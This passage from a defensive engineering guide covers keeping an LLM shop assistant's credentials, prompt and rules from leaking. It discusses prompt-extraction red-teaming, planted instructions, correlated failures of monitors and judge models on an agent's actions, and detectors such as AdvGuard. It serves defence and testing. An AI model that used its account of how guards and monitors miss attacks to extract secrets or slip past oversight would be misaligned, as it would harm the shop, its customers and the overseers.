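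Attackers in a test should know which guards are in place. Gandalf's players received a rough description of how each level worked, and the most successful SaTML teams worked out the defences for themselves. A real attacker may need weeks to work them out, and testers with only a few days can save that time by describing the guards to the attackers at the start.

Campaigns should allow long conversations and run well past the point where the results first look good. The developer should set the length in advance, to avoid the temptation to stop while no leaks have been found. Several campaigns with different attackers provide more information than one long campaign of the same total size. A developer who can't run 29 campaigns can still learn a lot from five, as long as the result is reported as "no leak in five campaigns" and not as a tiny leak rate per message.

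The developer can repeat the test with one guard removed at a time to find out what each contributes. Deep and colleagues removed only the output filter. Removing the secrecy instruction while keeping the filter would have shown how much the instruction still added. When comparing two models, the developer should use the same attackers for both instead of having each model attack itself.

### Testing harmless requests

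Before looking at the attack results, a shop should decide how much the guards may interfere with ordinary questions, as the SaTML organisers did.

The rate of wrongly blocked requests depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested. Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 legitimate prompts written to resemble attacks, such as a question about how to protect a password. With GPT-4, the level with the string filter wrongly blocked 3.4% of the ordinary prompts and 26.3% of the attack-like ones, mainly because an extra check blocked any message containing the word "password" or "secret". The long instruction wrongly blocked 0.2% of the ordinary prompts and 3.5% of the attack-like ones.

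Counting blocked replies misses some of the damage, because the long instruction made GPT-4's answers shorter and changed their content even when the model didn't refuse. The shop should have staff compare answers with and without the guards, not knowing which is which, and judge whether a customer would find both equally useful.

The best test material is a sample of the shop's own conversations, with personal details removed. It should include plenty of questions about refunds, limits and passwords, because the guards are most likely to make mistakes on those. The rule of three applies here too. If the guards block none of 1,000 harmless requests, the true rate of wrongful blocking could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 replies a day for an assistant that sends 100,000.

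## Combining the guards and running them

A string filter misses altered copies of a secret, and even a well-trained model occasionally reveals the secret when asked, so most secrets need more than one guard. The right combination depends on the kind of secret.

### Two guards for each kind of secret

| Secret | Main guard | Second guard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credentials**, such as the refund token | Keep them out of the model's input and let a broker use them | Output filter for the exact string | Someone persuades the model to misuse the broker |
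| **Prompt text** | Trained deference, with an instruction to keep the text confidential | Output filter for copied word sequences | Paraphrases and translations |
| **Rules and facts**, such as the £200 limit | Trained deference, if code can't apply the rule instead | Model-based monitor | Customers work out the rule from replies or outcomes |
| **Personal records** | Permission check before retrieval | Code that controls where data can go | Wrong permissions or a stolen login |

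A credential can stay out of the model's input, as OWASP recommends. The filter is there in case one gets back in through an error message or a log, where it will often appear verbatim.

The model has to read its prompt, so the prompt can't be removed. Training can make the model refuse to summarize the prompt as well as to copy it, while the filter reliably stops long verbatim passages. A company needs neither guard if it is willing to publish its prompt.

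A rule such as the £200 limit has no fixed wording for a filter to match, so its second guard is a monitor that checks for meaning. If code can apply the rule, the developer should remove it from the prompt and treat it like a credential.

The permission check is the main guard for a customer's address because it depends on who is logged in. The second guard covers cases where the model reads an address legitimately and then encounters planted instructions to send it elsewhere.

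### When two guards multiply protection

Suppose training fails to stop 1% of attacks, and a filter missed 10% of leaks in a separate test. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.1% of attacks get through both. This is correct only if the filter misses leaks from successful attacks as often as it missed leaks in the test.

An attack that alters the output can defeat both guards at once. For example, a request to encode a secret may get past the model's training and also hide the secret from the filter. If half of the attacks that get past the training also evade the filter this way, at least 0.5% of all attacks get through, five times the predicted share. If all of them do, the filter stops none of them.

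Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the shares of attacks that defeat each guard, and let ρ be the correlation between the two failures. The share that defeats both is:

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

With rates of 1% and 10%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the combined rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. The highest correlation possible with these rates, about 0.3, raises it to 1%.

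Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on an AI agent's actions fail together. A set of 174 fixed text rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two language models that each missed 10.5% had a joint miss rate of 5.2%, compared with 1.1% expected from independent errors. Pairing a model with the rules therefore reduced misses much more than pairing it with a second model.

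This result supports combining code with a monitor, but only seven dangerous actions got past both the rules and the judge, which is too few to establish that the two checks fail independently. The test also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on seven safeguards against harmful requests. For any two safeguards, they could not distinguish the overlap in failures from the overlap between two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model.

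A monitor built on the same model as the assistant is especially likely to share its weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research that found that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it.

A guard's own score is also a poor measure of what it adds to the other guards. In Yang's study, extra rules for cloud software cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but each additional action they caught would have been stopped anyway by at least one of the model judges. Developers should therefore test the whole combination of guards.

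False alarms also add up. If a filter blocks 1% of harmless replies and a monitor blocks 2%, together they may block 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of safeguards refused 83% of harmless test requests, more than the 60% expected from measuring each safeguard separately.

### Prompt leaks in 1,200 real applications

Yang and colleagues recovered prompts from most of the 1,200 public applications they tested, which shows how little protection many developers have in practice. They took 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The applications varied in popularity, function and category by design.

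The researchers sent each application a set of publicly known attack messages, ten times each. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if at least seven of the ten replies had consistent content and two researchers independently judged it to be the prompt. By this measure, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms. A model could conceivably invent the same false prompt seven times, so a few of the cases that developers didn't confirm may be wrong.

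About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure. Nobody saw the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak, so this figure doesn't directly show how much such instructions help. But even if all 136 had such an instruction, about 80% of the applications with one would still have leaked.

Yang and colleagues then compared defences on three small open models, using 50 realistic prompts. GPT-4.1 scored each defence from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt leaked and how useful the answers to harmless questions were. Each cell gives the leakage score, where lower is better, followed by the usefulness score, where higher is better:

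| Defence | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy instruction** | 4.73 / 7.29 | 6.14 / 7.64 | 5.76 / 6.64 |
| **PromptKeeper**, a statistical leak test | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| **PromptObfuscation**, a soft prompt | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | Not tested |
| **SysVec**, learned signals inside the model | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |
| **AREA**, the written prompt plus a soft prompt | 1.57 / 6.53 | 1.40 / 7.13 | 2.06 / 6.27 |

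The instruction kept the answers useful but protected weakly against attacks, while PromptKeeper made the answers much less useful and protected unevenly. The study calls PromptKeeper's approach "output detection", but it didn't test a filter that searches for fixed strings, so its scores don't show how well such a filter would work.

PromptObfuscation replaces the written prompt with a soft prompt, a list of trained numbers that the model receives in the same way as words. This leaves no readable text to copy. SysVec moves the prompt's effects into the model's internal calculations. Both methods leak very little, but they learn the prompt's behaviour from a limited set of examples and can lose rules that those examples don't cover.

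Yang and colleagues' own design, AREA, keeps the written prompt and adds a short soft prompt after the secrecy instruction. They had found that in successful attacks the model gave more weight to the attacker's message and less to that instruction, so they trained the soft prompt to reverse the shift. AREA had the best balance in their tests. It did worse against an attacker who chose messages by comparing the replies with the true prompt, an advantage a real attacker would not have. After 90 rounds, the replies contained paraphrases of the prompt, though mostly not exact copies.

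A shop that rents a hosted model usually can't add a soft prompt, because this requires access to the model's internals. The platform operator could add one, but would have to compute a new one whenever the shop changed its system prompt. On the small models tested, each computation took about nine minutes.

### Looking for extraction across a conversation

A persistent user can ask many questions that look harmless one at a time. AdvGuard, which Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, designed to detect this, looks for a pattern across the user's messages:

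1. A trained classifier scores each message and blocks obvious attempts to extract the prompt.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one, provided they are similar enough. Repeated rewordings of the same request form a growing cluster.
3. Once a cluster contains 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its links are unusually numerous and strong compared with those in other clusters.
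4. If they are, a second classifier examines the pattern of links. It tries to separate attacks from honest work that also involves repetition, such as editing a document. If it decides that the cluster is an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on three collections of ordinary conversations with attacks mixed in. It caught every attack message and wrongly flagged between 1.34% and 3.42% of harmless ones. They also placed it in front of four models and tested it against two attack programs that adapt to replies. The programs recovered the exact prompt in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% without protection. The models were small or old, but the choice of model matters less than it does for many other defences because AdvGuard reads only the user's messages.

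The low error rates may not carry over to a shop. The false-positive rate evidently depends on the setup, because when Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard's stages separately, the complete system flagged no harmless messages in two of the same three collections. Conversations averaged between about 4 and 12 turns, depending on the collection, but AdvGuard needs 30 linked messages to analyse a cluster. A shop would therefore have to track each account across many conversations or rely on the first classifier, which by itself caught only 69% of the attack messages in the stage-by-stage test.

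AdvGuard also can't connect messages from different accounts, and it doesn't examine text that arrives through documents or tools. It doesn't receive the replies, so it can't detect whether a secret has leaked. An output filter can detect a leaked string but not a suspicious series of questions, so it is useful to run both.

### Ten attackers among 100,000 conversations

If AdvGuard wrongly flags 1.34% of 100,000 harmless conversations, it raises 1,340 false alarms. Suppose there are also ten real attackers and it catches them all. The share of alerts that are genuine is:

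10 / (10 + 1,340) ≈ 0.7%

With the same detector, about 89% of alerts would be genuine if one conversation in ten were an attack. Nayan and colleagues made 10% of messages attacks in their main tests, but a shop will usually see a far smaller share.

The published false-alarm rate applies to individual messages, so the share of harmless conversations that trigger an alarm could be much higher. If each message in a ten-message conversation has an independent 1.34% chance of a false alarm, about 12.6% of harmless conversations will trigger at least one. Errors probably cluster in certain conversations rather than occurring independently, so a shop should measure this share on its own traffic.

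Automatic blocking would cut off at least 1,340 honest customers to stop ten attackers. The shop should reserve it for signals that almost never occur by accident, such as the refund token appearing in a reply. For a weaker signal, the software could slow the conversation down or send refund requests to staff.

Staff could instead review every alert. At 100,000 replies a day and ten replies per conversation, the shop handles 100,000 conversations in ten days. At two minutes per alert, checking the 1,350 alerts would take four and a half hours a day, or 45 hours in total to find one attacker.

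A second signal can make the queue manageable. Suppose another check flags 80% of attackers and 1% of the honest customers AdvGuard already flagged. Requiring both signals leaves about 13 false alarms and 8 real attackers, so more than a third of the alerts are genuine. This estimate depends on the two checks making different mistakes, but an honest customer with a long refund dispute may trigger both.

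Sending a case to staff protects nothing if the conversation continues before anyone looks at it. One of the judges in Yang's study flagged 47 of 560 dangerous actions for human review. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if those flags count as catches, and 9.8% if they don't.

### Limiting attempts and changing secrets

A message limit gives an attacker fewer chances. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.01% chance of extracting a rule from the prompt. At 50 messages a day, one account can make 1,500 attempts in a month, which gives a 14% chance of success. Over a year the chance rises to 84%. The shop should apply the limit to accounts, not conversations, and watch for many new accounts behaving alike.

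Changing the secret regularly makes a successful attack less useful, though no less likely. If the shop changes its refund limit every month, a figure that someone extracts in March may be wrong in April. This method can't protect personal records such as a customer's address, which doesn't change on a schedule.

For the refund token, the broker can make the change automatically:

1. It creates a new token and registers it with the output filter before anyone uses it.
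2. It starts using the new token while the refund service briefly accepts both.
3. The refund service stops accepting the old token.
4. The filter keeps looking for the old one, because its appearance would show that a copy survives in a log or a file.

After an alert, the refund service should reject the exposed token at once, even if this interrupts refunds for a few minutes. Staff should then look for refunds made with the token since the earliest possible leak. Yang and colleagues found a key for a mapping service in the prompt of a popular travel planner, and the developer cancelled the key after they reported the leak. Replacing the key every month would have limited how long a thief could use it even if nobody had reported the leak, though the prompt would have exposed each new key too.

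### Keeping secrets out of logs

Staff need records to investigate an alert, but the routine log can hold only the conversation's identifier, the rule that triggered the alert, and the model and prompt versions. If staff also need the messages, a separate store with few authorised readers can keep them for a short period.

The developer should remove registered secrets from text before writing it to any log, including logs of tool calls and failed requests, because a filter that runs only on text sent to the customer does not protect these logs. A tool that detects attacks across conversations needs some history, and the developer should set a deletion date for that history.

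### Retesting after a change

A new model, a reworded prompt or an extra tool can weaken a guard that worked before. Yang, who measured how checks on an agent's actions overlap, found large differences between versions of one judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of 560 dangerous actions and raised 76 false alarms on 379 harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 but raised only 4 false alarms. Earlier results recorded as Sonnet 4.6, which used different instructions and larger batches, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms, so a judge's behaviour can change a lot even when its version apparently stays the same.

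The developer may not know that the model has changed. In 50 of 112 batches in the same study, the service supplied a version of Claude Opus that Yang had not requested, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field that identified the model that had answered. The shop's software should save that field with every reply and alert staff when it changes.

After each change, the developer can run a short automatic test that plants harmless strings in replies, tries known attacks and asks a set of ordinary customer questions. A new model or a substantial change to the prompt also needs longer testing by attackers who adapt. In Deep and colleagues' tests, most defences looked strong for the first 25 rounds, and several failed much later.

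### Who is responsible for each guard

According to Serpa and colleagues, the application's owner usually controls the prompt and the surrounding software but not the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The model provider is therefore responsible for training the model to defer to the system prompt and for telling customers when a version changes. The developer is responsible for what enters the prompt, who may retrieve which records, what the tools can do, and whether the output filter runs on every reply. If a platform sits between them, its operator may control some of these guards.

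A developer can't expect a provider to repair every leak, and so remains responsible for any credential in the prompt even when the model fails to protect it. All six platforms acknowledged Yang and colleagues' reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classed the problem as a medium-severity vulnerability, but the researchers found no standard remedy. They quote OpenAI's policy that model safety issues don't suit its bug bounty programme because they are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

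The provider also processes everything the shop sends to a hosted model, and no output filter can protect data that leaks from the provider's own systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends contract terms to cover this processing, and private deployment for sensitive data. The contract should state how long the provider keeps prompts and replies, who may read them, and how quickly the provider will report a breach.

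### The shop's complete design

The shop can now decide what to do with its four secrets. It moves the token to the broker and the £200 rule to the broker's code. It loads an address only when the logged-in customer's question requires it. The prompt then contains little more than instructions about tone and tasks, which the shop could publish without much loss. The model no longer decides on refunds, so a loyal customer with a damaged parcel has to wait for staff to make an exception.

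A message then goes through these steps:

1. The software identifies the customer from her login and checks her account's message limit.
2. It sends the model the prompt, the conversation and only the order fields that the question needs.
3. If the model requests a refund, the broker checks the order, the amount and the customer's monthly total. It pays automatically up to £200, except for a small random share of requests, which go to staff along with larger ones.
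4. If the model requests a cancellation, the customer has to confirm it with a button that the model can't press.
5. If the model writes an email, code sends it only to the address on the customer's account. Code also builds any links and blocks outside images, a narrower version of the restricted modes that vendors offer.
6. The output filter searches every reply, email and tool request for the token, staff passwords and canaries. It withholds any text that contains a match and alerts staff.

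The shop can leave out the model-based monitor. In OpenAI's trial with paid attackers, a monitor seemed to reduce successful attacks. Here it would mainly protect a prompt that contains nothing valuable, and it would delay replies and block some harmless ones. If the shop later puts the £200 rule back in the prompt, it should add a monitor that blocks every statement about refund limits.

Several risks remain. A dishonest customer can still lie about a broken lamp and get a refund he isn't owed, though the monthly cap limits the loss from each account. Customers who compare enough refunds can estimate the £200 threshold. Someone who steals a customer's password can pass every check and get her address. Planted text in a review can still make the model give wrong information about a product, even though it can't make the broker pay a stranger.

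The code may also fail. A programmer might add a text-message service and forget to connect it to the output filter, just as Microsoft's code failed to apply its email policy to two folders. The developer should keep a list of every route by which text can leave the system and send a planted test string through each one after every release.
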